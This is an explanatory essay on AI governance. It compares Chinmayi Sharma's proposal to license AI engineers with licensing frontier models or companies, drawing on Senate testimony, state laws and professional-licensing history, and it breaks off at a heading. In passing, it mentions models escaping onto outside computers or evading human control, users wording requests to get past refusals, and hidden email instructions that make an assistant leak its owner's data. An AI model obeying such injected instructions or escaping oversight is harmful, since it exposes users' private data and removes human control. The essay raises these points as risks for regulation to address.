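# Licensing AI engineers or licensing AI models and companies: Chinmayi Sharma's proposal and its rival

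## The case for licensing models and companies

A license is permission that the law requires someone to get before beginning an activity, and that the licensing authority can later withdraw. Doctors need one to practice, and banks need one to take deposits. In artificial intelligence, a license could apply to a person, a model or a company. An individual would need a professional license to practice. A developer would need a model license from the government to train or release a particular AI model, the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT. A firm would need a company license from the government to develop advanced AI at all, whatever models it builds. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that the engineers who build commercial AI should need a license, as doctors do. The better-known proposals would license the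 model or the company.

Registration, disclosure and audits are related to licensing but weaker, because none of them by itself stops a release. Registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is and what it is building, but not to wait for approval. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield counts registration of the most advanced models as part of the legal infrastructure that AI needs and that later rules can build on (Hadfield 2026). Disclosure means publishing information, and an audit means that an outsider checks the developer's work.

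A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Hardly anyone wants to license every chatbot, so each scheme needs a threshold of computing power, capability or revenue above which the rule applies.

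### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of three witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was slightly softer, referring instead to "licensing or registration requirements."

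In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asks each witness for two or three rules they would impose if put in charge. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could later revoke those licenses. He then asked for safety standards in the form of specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he called for audits by independent experts, so that the company and the agency would not be the only ones judging the model.

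Lindsey Graham compared licensing AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license. He asked whether the threat of going out of business would give developers a reason to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have the power to revoke licenses. Jon Ossoff asked what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold, which is harder to write but more accurate, and gave as examples a model that can change a person's beliefs or behavior and a model that can help create novel biological agents. Startups, open-source developers and researchers below the threshold would face a lighter framework.

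When Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a tool, Altman replied that the models of the day did not need one. He was proposing licenses for later systems that came closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a product reached about 100 million people. The developer would have to show why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge the case. An agency would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Marcus based the requirement on the size of the audience, while Altman based it on the power of the model. Unlike Altman's test, Marcus's could cover a modest chatbot with a huge audience but miss a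 very dangerous model with hardly any users.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. She called this "precision regulation." She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary but that some tools might need a license, and later told Cory Booker that she could imagine a specialized regulator. Hirono doubted that rules about use could work for a tool that will write a joke for one person and fraudulent election material for the next. This is the basic difficulty with IBM's approach, and it is why advocates of licensing start with the model.

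Most of the senators were receptive. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. The two senators who led the subcommittee had the sharpest doubts. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, warned that companies would "run circles" around any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

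Blumenthal and Hawley nonetheless put licensing first in the bipartisan framework they published that September. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. This went further than Altman's proposal, since he thought models like GPT-4 did not yet need a license. The framework also kept the right to sue that Hawley had favored, but Congress never enacted it.

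### Why permission should come first

The witnesses had proposed a remedy but only outlined a justification for it. That summer, 24 researchers gave a much fuller one in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, the kind of firms the paper discusses regulating. The paper covers highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Its argument rests on the possibility of such harm, because it starts from how little anyone knows about a new model.

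As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Anderljung and colleagues concede that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Their argument does not depend on the jumps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything, and people keep improving it after release. They train it further on their own data, connect it to search engines and calculators, or discover that it does better when they ask it to reason step by step.

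Safeguards can also fail once a model is in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data. Developers often can't solve the problem by removing a dangerous skill, because the same skill has good uses and whether a use is harmful depends on context the developer never sees.

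A model is also hard to recall once it has spread. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could make it. A developer may publish the parameters, a thief may take them, or a rival may reproduce the model, as rivals commonly did within a year or two. Meta shared the parameters of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

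A developer could release a model without knowing that it can do something dangerous. If the safeguards then fail, criminals or a hostile government may have copies by the time anyone notices. A fine would punish the developer but wouldn't remove those copies, so supporters of licensing models and companies prefer to require permission beforehand.

The argument is strong if an examiner can recognize a dangerous model before release, but its first premise casts doubt on that, because capabilities that escape the developer's tests may escape the licensing agency's tests too. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed. They wanted developers to repeat their assessments after release as new information came in, and to update the safeguards. That helps much less with a model people have already downloaded than with one they reach through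 the developer's own servers, where the developer can restrict it or switch it off.

The paper puts licensing at the end of a sequence. Government, industry and outside experts first need to agree on safety standards, so that examiners have criteria to apply. Regulators also need information, which they would get through reporting duties, registration and whistleblower protection. The final step is making developers comply, and the options range from voluntary certification to fines to licensing.

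The basic version is a deployment license. Before releasing a frontier model widely, a developer would have to show that it met the standards, and it would have to keep meeting them to keep the license. Under the paper's initial standards, the developer would assess the model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, have outside experts examine it, decide whether and how to release it based on the risk, and monitor it after release. The closest parallel is the drug industry, where companies may sell a product only after proper testing.

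A deployment license would leave a gap, because a model can do harm before anyone deploys it widely. Thieves can steal it, staff and contractors use it internally, and some firms may never offer a model to the public, and instead use it to create intellectual property to sell. So Anderljung and colleagues also consider a development license, which a firm would need before it began training. To get one, a firm might have to show adequate security against theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks of each new training run before starting it. Approval this early is unusual but has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins in the United States must register with the government and accept inspections.

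At either stage, the government could license the activity (a particular training run or release) or the company that carries it out. The paper addresses this choice only in a footnote.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, rather than introduce it immediately. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They worried particularly about small firms and suggested subsidies to offset compliance costs. Their case is therefore conditional, and it gets stronger as models become more capable. By June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on security grounds, officials were acting as though the condition had been met.

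### Regulating the company instead of the model

Licensing a model requires officials to identify what they have approved. Developers revise their models constantly, and it is unclear how much retraining, or how many new tools, would make an approved model a new one that needs another application. This question matters far less if the license or rule applies to the company.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has made this case for some time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball expects computing-power thresholds to become outdated and would instead use a firm's spending on research and development, which companies already track carefully because it is tax-deductible.

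He returned to the subject after the June restrictions in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The essay describes the government's nominally voluntary testing program as a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. In the longer text in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he doubted that a written standard would solve the problem, because one issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. Delay is also expensive, because a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week spent waiting for approval shortens that period.

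Ball would build on existing state laws and the safety frameworks developers already write for themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), private auditors would check compliance, and the government would supervise the auditors. SmarterX, an AI education company, adds that the auditors would also examine how a developer governs the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Auditing the company could therefore cover work that a deployment license would miss, since a developer could use an unreleased model for months to help build its successor without ever applying for such a license.

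Ball says he has always focused on companies partly because American courts may treat the creation and use of language models as constitutionally protected expression, which would limit how closely a government could regulate them.

His scheme, however, would credential the auditor and let firms develop AI without permission, so it is not a company license. A true company license would add the power that Graham asked about in 2023, to put a developer out of business. Both have a weakness that a model license avoids, because a threshold based on a firm's size or spending will miss a small firm that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model. The assessors also don't have to be private. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on one developer's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment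 could be faster and more independent.

Ball has since announced on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he is joining OpenAI, one of the companies his proposal would regulate, to build a team on frontier AI policy. His 2025 paper shows that he held these views before taking the job, but the connection is relevant to anyone weighing the proposal.

### OpenAI's changes of position

Altman had moved away from licensing before Ball wrote that essay. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. He took the same position in Washington in June 2026, just after President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing before full release. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with his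 message, that he urged lawmakers to reject mandatory approval and to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department, with more government scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons.

OpenAI shifted again in September, when it called for binding national safety rules a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model it had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. Euronews reported the change in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). Days later Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest developers to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

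The extent of Altman's reversal is debatable, because the list he gave Kennedy in 2023 already included independent audits. But the first item on that list was a licensing agency, and he has since argued against mandatory approval. The timing is hard to reconcile with his earlier testimony. In 2023 he said that the models of the day did not need a license but that much more powerful ones would, yet he opposed the requirement after more powerful models arrived. Concern about competition could explain the change, since even at the first hearing he warned that an agency might slow American industry and let China move ahead. Commercial interest could also explain it, and his public statements do not show which mattered more.

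### What American law requires

The laws American states have passed look more like OpenAI's recent position than Altman's 2023 proposal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones, close to what the industry already did, had become law. Even California's SB 1047, one of the more demanding bills, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, left the decision to release a model with its developer.

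Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has opened registration for these developers, which requires them to identify themselves but does not involve a ruling on their models. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called the first state law to require annual independent audits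 of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of the three requires developers to get a license. New York's revenue test also makes the company at least part of what the law regulates, as Ball recommends.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was still a bill in Congress when OpenAI endorsed its audit provisions in mid-September 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released an earlier House proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June. According to *The Inspector*, a critical essay on the website DEV Community, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent organizations to audit them twice a year, and it would freeze state AI laws for three years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the auditors.

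## Sharma's case for licensing engineers

Sharma wants to place requirements on individual engineers before a product exists, whereas Altman's licensing agency, Ball's auditors and the new state laws all place theirs on a company or its models. Her proposal, which she calls professionalization, combines required education, licenses, binding standards, discipline by peers and malpractice liability. It would cover people who build any commercial AI, including credit scoring and medical software, regardless of how much computing power a model uses.

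### Where the harm begins

Sharma's first premise is that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions, which may be technical or ethical. An engineer who trains a house-price model on data from Seattle and then uses it in Oaxaca has made a technical mistake, and the predictions will be wrong. One who trains a chatbot on 8chan, an online forum full of bigotry, has made an ethical mistake, even if the chatbot works as designed.

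Sharma argues that engineers make ethical decisions that have no clear right answer, with no particular training for it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and sentencing, scores each defendant's risk of reoffending. Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely to have received a high score. Researchers showed that no design could treat both groups equally in both respects, so someone had to choose between the two kinds of fairness, and in Sharma's account that choice fell to the engineers.

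Users usually can't see or reverse such choices. What a model learns in training is hard to remove, and guardrails added afterward often fail. Sharma concludes that safety has to come from the people who select the data, configure the model and test it. As evidence that many of them lack the necessary skills, she cites a finding that only a third of developers know how to test a system properly for risks.

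Sharma opens with the COVID-19 pandemic. Within months, developers built hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become, and she calls the results "useless at best, harmful at worst." One group reported using its tool for reading lung scans on 1,300 patients a day in 16 hospitals.

She relies on two reviews of these tools. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues published one of them, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, in 2020 and updated it until 2022. The final version covers 731 "new prediction models or validations." Sharma describes these as 731 AI systems, which overstates the number, because many entries are new tests of existing models and some of the models are simple point scores. The final version concentrates on the 606 entries about prognosis. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of these at high risk of bias, so the reported accuracy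 was probably overstated. The most common faults were too few patients and poor evaluation of performance. Only five models performed adequately in sound studies.

The other review covered machine-learning models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers examined 62 papers in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. In 16 of the papers, the comparison group came from a set of pneumonia images of children aged one to five. A model could score well on such data just by telling children from adults.

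These figures are strong evidence of bad engineering but weaker evidence for licensing engineers, because both reviews covered research papers and Sharma would exempt research. Her rules would have applied to a commercial tool in use at 16 hospitals, but not to a model that was published and never deployed.

### Why she would not leave it to others

Even skilled engineers work for companies, which Sharma argues make money by releasing products quickly. Several large firms had held back their own chatbots over concerns about false answers and bigotry, then released them once ChatGPT threatened their position. In her best example, which is older, Google built a facial recognition tool that could identify strangers and decided it was too dangerous to release. Clearview AI, a startup, later sold the same capability. Its founder had no real AI engineering background and worked from free code and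 published research papers. A license for frontier models would not have covered Clearview, since its product needed nothing close to frontier computing power. Requiring a professional license would at least have made the founder's business illegal until he qualified or hired someone who had.

Sharma compares an AI system to a pill, whose quality nobody can judge by looking, so customers can't recognize the bad products they might otherwise punish. Experts also struggle to judge AI systems. One highly accurate model for predicting pneumonia deaths relied on assumptions that made no medical sense, and its designers noticed only because they had made it partly transparent.

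Sharma also has little confidence in regulators. Rules change more slowly than the technology, and governments can't match industry salaries for the people who understand it. In 2011, about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into academia, but by 2021 more than twice as many went into industry. She also worries that companies will capture the regulator and that model licensing favors large firms. She criticizes thresholds based on computing power because no widely available model reached them when lawmakers in the United States and Europe adopted them, though many models were already causing harm.

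Lawsuits are the last alternative she considers, and she sees three obstacles. A plaintiff needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own, but many AI harms are small and spread over many people. The plaintiff must then prove causation, which is difficult when nobody can explain how the system reached its answer. Finally, Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, may protect AI companies. This obstacle is the least certain because a chatbot composes its own sentences, and Sharma says only that the law "may" bar such suits.

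Sharma focuses on engineers because they directly control the design. She describes two kinds of bad engineer, those who don't know how to build a better system and those whose employers tell them not to. An examination might fix the first problem, but the second requires giving engineers more power relative to their employers, and most of her institutional design is meant to do that.

### What an engineer would have to do

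An aspiring AI engineer would begin with a degree from an accredited program. Universities already offer such degrees, which share many courses, but Sharma says very few require students to study safety, security or ethics. The graduate would then need a license from a new federal board. American states usually license professions, but she prefers one national body because AI products cross state lines easily. Congress would set the board's powers and membership, and some members would come from the general public.

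The board's first job would be to define "AI engineer." Training a model clearly counts, but Sharma leaves open whether collecting the training data or testing the finished model does. She wants the board, instead of Congress, to decide this so that the definition can change. In medicine, for example, nurse practitioners now do work that once belonged to physicians. AI engineering might also develop several grades of license, or leave some tasks to people without one. Developers' use of AI to build new AI makes the definition harder, because the board would have to decide who is responsible for the work the AI did.

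The next part of Sharma's proposal is a set of binding standards, written by the board and professional associations. She wants detailed instructions for practice, not just a general promise to be ethical. Her model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting and testing criteria, and taking public criticism. She calls existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. But six years is a very long time in AI, and a profession that wrote its rules this way would be open to her own complaint that regulators are slow. It would have to publish shorter rules more often, and probably accept that some would be wrong.

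Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. The board would investigate, hold a hearing in serious cases and allow an appeal. It could fine an engineer, order more training, limit the kinds of work they may do, or suspend or revoke their license. Complainants would not need legal standing, so the board could act on harms too diffuse for a lawsuit.

### How customary care works

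The final part of the package is malpractice liability. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant acted reasonably, and it can consider or ignore evidence of what others in the industry do. In a malpractice case, the jury decides whether the defendant exercised customary care, which means doing what competent members of the profession accept. Expert witnesses explain that standard, and the jury has to follow it.

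Licensing would expose AI engineers to malpractice suits, a serious new risk. Software developers now generally escape liability, and American courts have declined to treat programming as a profession because no licensing law or enforceable professional code governs it. Sharma therefore thinks malpractice suits can't work without the license. Once engineers were professionals, some people harmed by their work could sue even if they hadn't bought anything from them, and no contract could waive that right. If the standards also required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors do in their notes, a plaintiff would have a better chance of finding where the mistake happened.

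The same test protects a careful engineer. Suppose an engineer builds a tool that tells a hospital which patients to admit first, and accepted practice is to try such a tool on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. If the engineer skips that step and a patient dies after being sent home on the tool's recommendation, expert witnesses will testify that competent engineers don't skip it. If the engineer took that step and the tool failed because a new variant had changed the disease, the engineer has a good defense, even before an angry jury. An engineer may also hold a minority view if responsible authorities support it. Sharma's example is the view that generative AI should only quote from identifiable sources.

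Customary care is a weak standard when the custom itself is poor. Of the 62 papers on COVID-19 imaging, 48 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. A court that looked at what most of these modelers did might have excused the practice that the reviewers condemned. Sharma's scheme therefore depends heavily on the written standards, which would have to be stricter than ordinary practice and which courts would have to accept as the measure of competence.

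### Who answers for the whole

Large teams build most AI products, so each member can blame someone else. Sharma takes her answer from civil engineering. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. By her account, the primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the walkway he was not managing. He assumed the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistake, but nobody did.

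He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is legally and ethically responsible for all of the structural design. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI. Whoever gives final approval to a product would be responsible for everything that went into it, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

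The case is a mixed precedent. Civil engineering was already licensed in 1981, and licensing did not prevent the collapse. But the profession could settle who was responsible, which is valuable in a field like AI, where it tends to be hard to hold any one person in an organization responsible. The rule would suit a hospital tool with a narrow purpose and known tests. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, since Anderljung and colleagues found that no comprehensive way to evaluate one existed. An engineer can check the calculations for a walkway before sealing the design, but the person who signed for a frontier model would be vouching for behavior that nobody knows how to check fully. A company might also pay someone well to take the blame.

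### The power to refuse

A license is also meant to help engineers refuse an employer's orders. Sharma compares them to hospital doctors. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the profession banned the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one openly. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them their own reason to avoid such orders.

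Some evidence suggests that employees want this kind of protection. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published on Tech Policy Press, records a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on September 17, 2024, at which four people with experience inside AI companies testified. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said people at several companies had told her they wanted outside guardrails they could point to for help in slowing down. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said the company often picked a release date first and then fitted the safety work around it. He also said departing employees would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

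Under a licensing system, an engineer who obeyed an order to skip a required test could lose the right to work anywhere in the field. Any replacement would face the same risk, so the company would gain very little by firing an engineer who refused. This is probably the strongest part of Sharma's case, because the whole workforce would have the same reason to refuse.

The safety resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 show how far that constraint might reach. An engineer without a license can resign, but the company can hire someone else. A licensed engineer could stay and refuse the work, though only if it broke a written standard. Many safety objections are broader. Saunders told the senators that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in it to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence. No rule about data or testing covers that complaint, and a profession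 would have to be remarkably united to forbid its members from building artificial general intelligence when most of its leading employers exist to build it.

The customary care standard makes the difficulty worse. It protects any approach that a responsible body of engineers supports, and the colleagues who stay may well count as one. A company could give the disputed work to one of them, who could do it in good conscience without risking their license. The power to refuse would therefore be most useful against clear shortcuts and least useful in disputes over whether a company should build a system at all.

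### Can a profession come before its standards?

Sharma reports the most direct scholarly objection, from Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who had earlier argued for holding software developers to a professional standard of care. Choi is skeptical of doing the same for AI engineers because their field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Without an accepted way of doing the work, expert witnesses would have no firm standard to describe to a jury.

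Sharma replies that this is a reason to create the profession, since professions produce standards. Her main example is medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons would pick up a dropped instrument and keep using it. Many malpractice suits pushed doctors to seek licensing laws. Medical schools introduced entrance exams, longer courses and basic science, and the profession gradually won back public trust. She adds that doctors still prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, so a field doesn't need complete knowledge to forbid its worst practices.

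The history supports her only in part. Licensing and better schools spread what medicine knew, but a licensing board could not have taught surgeons to sterilize their instruments before bacteriology. Choi's objection looks right for frontier models for now, because researchers are still looking for reliable ways to predict and control the models' behavior.

It is much less convincing for ordinary AI products. Wynants and colleagues judged the COVID-19 models using a published checklist for assessing bias, and they urged modelers to follow an existing reporting guideline. Most of the modelers had failed to follow settled methods, which is the kind of failure a licensing board could punish.

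### Reception

Sharma published an early version of the idea on the legal website Lawfare in December 2023, and later presented it at law schools and at a Stanford conference on trust and safety. David Evan Harris, who had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, raised it in Congress at the September 2024 hearing. Senator Kennedy, who had asked Altman for his list of rules the year before, asked what good a license would do. Harris answered that lawyers and doctors need one to practice and lose it if they violate their profession's code, and that he saw no reason to treat technology differently. When Kennedy asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce such a code, Harris said Sharma had been writing about "a malpractice regime for engineers who develop AI." Kennedy interrupted to ask about liability, so malpractice was the only part of her plan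 the senators heard about.

Harris was a sympathetic witness and not entirely independent, since Sharma thanks him in her article for his insight into the proposal. She also thanks Choi, despite their disagreement. In the new state laws, lawmakers have so far chosen to regulate developers instead of engineers.

Harris saw the two kinds of license as compatible. Earlier in the same hearing, he had recommended licensing AI systems and the companies that make them, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. Sharma's position also allows for both. She calls regulation and litigation "insufficient on their own" and says government rules work best in a supporting role. A developer could therefore need both the government's permission and a licensed engineer's signature to release a model, and the engineer could refuse to sign even after the government had approved it.

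## Capture and enforcement

A license gives power to whoever sets its requirements, and the people it is meant to restrain have the strongest reason to influence those requirements. This influence is known as regulatory capture. Firms may weaken a rule until it hardly restrains them, or welcome a demanding rule because they can afford to comply and their rivals can't.

### Who gains from a license

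Sharma accuses the leading AI companies of trying to shape regulation in their favor. In Europe, OpenAI claimed a "key victory" after persuading regulators to drop many of the restrictions proposed for the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the industry supported a new agency to license AI systems. She is suspicious of this support because high compliance costs limit how many developers can enter the market.

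Sharma argues that licensing models or companies would also concentrate talent, because engineers would gather at the big firms. A professional license belongs to the engineer, who could leave a big firm, start a company and use the license to reassure investors and clients.

Supporters of model licensing reply that a threshold can exempt small developers. Altman proposed a lighter framework for startups in 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would likewise apply its rules only to the most advanced systems, and it assumes that their developers can handle some regulatory uncertainty. Such an exemption protects a small firm that sells scheduling software, but it does much less for a firm trying to catch up with the leaders, which would bear the full cost of licensing just as its models became good enough to compete.

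OpenAI's later behavior counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the company wanted a licensing agency mainly to keep rivals out. It had at least as much reason to want that in 2025, when Altman was arguing against mandatory approval. But a license could shut out rivals whatever its supporters intended, so the cost of compliance is a better objection to licensing than the companies' motives.

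The portable license is an advantage where a new firm mainly needs skill, as with much medical or credit-scoring software. A frontier developer also needs enormous computing power, which a license does not provide. Sharma cites an estimate that training a system, which then cost about $4 million, could cost $500 million within ten years.

### How licensing boards behave

Professions can capture their own regulators too. Sharma concedes that some licenses are hard to justify and notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She discusses three ways a profession can fail the public and proposes remedies for each.

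A profession can lower its own standards. When doctors lost public favor and faced a new wave of lawsuits, they invited state legislatures to take control of medical standards. The legislatures wrote guidelines into statutes, but the guidelines went out of date, and patients could not challenge them as too weak. Sharma wants Congress to refuse to write such guidelines for AI engineers into statute, and to stop insurers from pushing standards down to save money.

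Discipline can also be weak. State medical boards are short of staff and money, and the public often sees their work as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated." Sharma would give the federal board ample funding, make its disciplinary process transparent, and appoint lay members who want the standards enforced. She would also consider handing enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

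Professionals can keep newcomers out of their field. Doctors who control medical boards have limited the number of doctors while requiring a doctor's involvement in care that doesn't need one. To counter this, Sharma proposes closer government supervision, a board with equal numbers of practicing and non-practicing engineers, and the use of antitrust law.

*The Licensing Racket* (2025), by Rebecca Haw Allensworth, gives reason to doubt that these remedies would be enough. Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions. Boards tended to raise the barriers to entry over time, according to *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the book. A review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts one of her examples. Tennessee's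 board for alcohol and drug counselors raised its supervised practice requirement from 1,500 hours to 6,000 over 30 years. Six thousand hours is about three years of full-time work.

The same boards were lenient with people who already had a license. Allensworth describes members who are "primed to see the humanity in their fallen colleagues" and who have too little information to judge them. Doctors who keep their licenses after a disciplinary hearing often can't work for the best hospitals, so they end up treating people who are poor, uninsured or in prison. Similarly, an AI engineer whom the large developers would no longer hire might build software for a county jail or a small clinic, where nobody could tell good work from bad.

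Like Sharma, she wants boards to have more money, more expertise and more outside members. But she warns that "this may not be enough" and encourages states to consider abolishing the boards and making the decisions themselves. This is awkward for Sharma, who wants engineers to govern themselves because the government lacks expertise. If the FTC had to decide whether an engineer had tested a model properly, it would need some of the people Sharma says the government can't afford to hire. It would need fewer of them to judge one engineer against a written standard than to write the standard, so the division of labor could work, but engineers would govern themselves much less than doctors do.

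Antitrust law looks like the weakest of the safeguards against capture. The Supreme Court's main decision on antitrust and licensing boards, in 2015, concerned North Carolina's dental board, a state body run by practicing dentists. Sharma wants a federal board, which might be entirely exempt from antitrust law unless Congress made it subject to that law.

An AI licensing board that protected its own members could also end up protecting their employers. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because doctors work for thousands of hospitals and practices. Frontier AI engineers work for a handful of companies, whose employees would probably fill many of the board's seats for practicing engineers.

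Allensworth thinks licensing makes sense when a job is dangerous and requires professional judgment to do well. Building a tool that decides which patients a hospital admits would pass that test, but building one that recommends shoes would not. Sharma's license would cover both, and a narrower one would be easier to defend.

### Thresholds and definitions

A model license would be easier to enforce in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models. But it is hard to choose a threshold that stays useful. Sharma complains that existing thresholds missed models already doing harm, and she points out that some dangerous systems need little computing power, such as a program built from stored expert knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing power, and a legal threshold gives them another reason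 to try. Nvidia responded similarly to American export controls on fast chips, designing slower ones for China that fell below the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. A threshold based on training would miss both. Neel Guha and colleagues, whose research Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* summarizes, argue that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who needs a license and standards for testing models, all of which would take months or years to establish. They warn that the burden would fall hardest on developers with few resources and could impede useful safety research.

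A threshold based on capability avoids some of these problems, at least in cybersecurity. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the National Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and use it to decide which models the government should review before release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that this is a workable basis for regulation, because whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions. The article admits that it is much harder to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

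A professional license would cover far more people, and the board would have to decide who needed one. Sharma separates the practice of AI engineering from the science, so people in research labs wouldn't need a license, just as a doctor testing new treatments in a laboratory is not practicing medicine. But frontier developers both do research and build products, often with the same staff, so a company could call most of its engineers researchers until shortly before a release.

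American engineering bodies have tried to license software engineers, with little success. Texas was the first state to license them, in 1998. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (2018), the society and three partners later developed an exam for software engineers. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, first offered it in 2013. The first five sittings had 81 candidates in all, and only 19 people registered for the next one, in April 2018. The council decided to phase out the exam. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam that many competent software engineers had no preparation for.

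The exam probably failed mainly because hardly anyone needed the license. Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, which is called the industrial exemption. The exam's failure is therefore weak evidence against a compulsory license for AI engineers. But most people who build commercial AI work for a company, so an industrial exemption would leave Sharma's board with very few people to license. There would surely be heavy lobbying for one, which Congress would have to resist.

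### When AI writes the code

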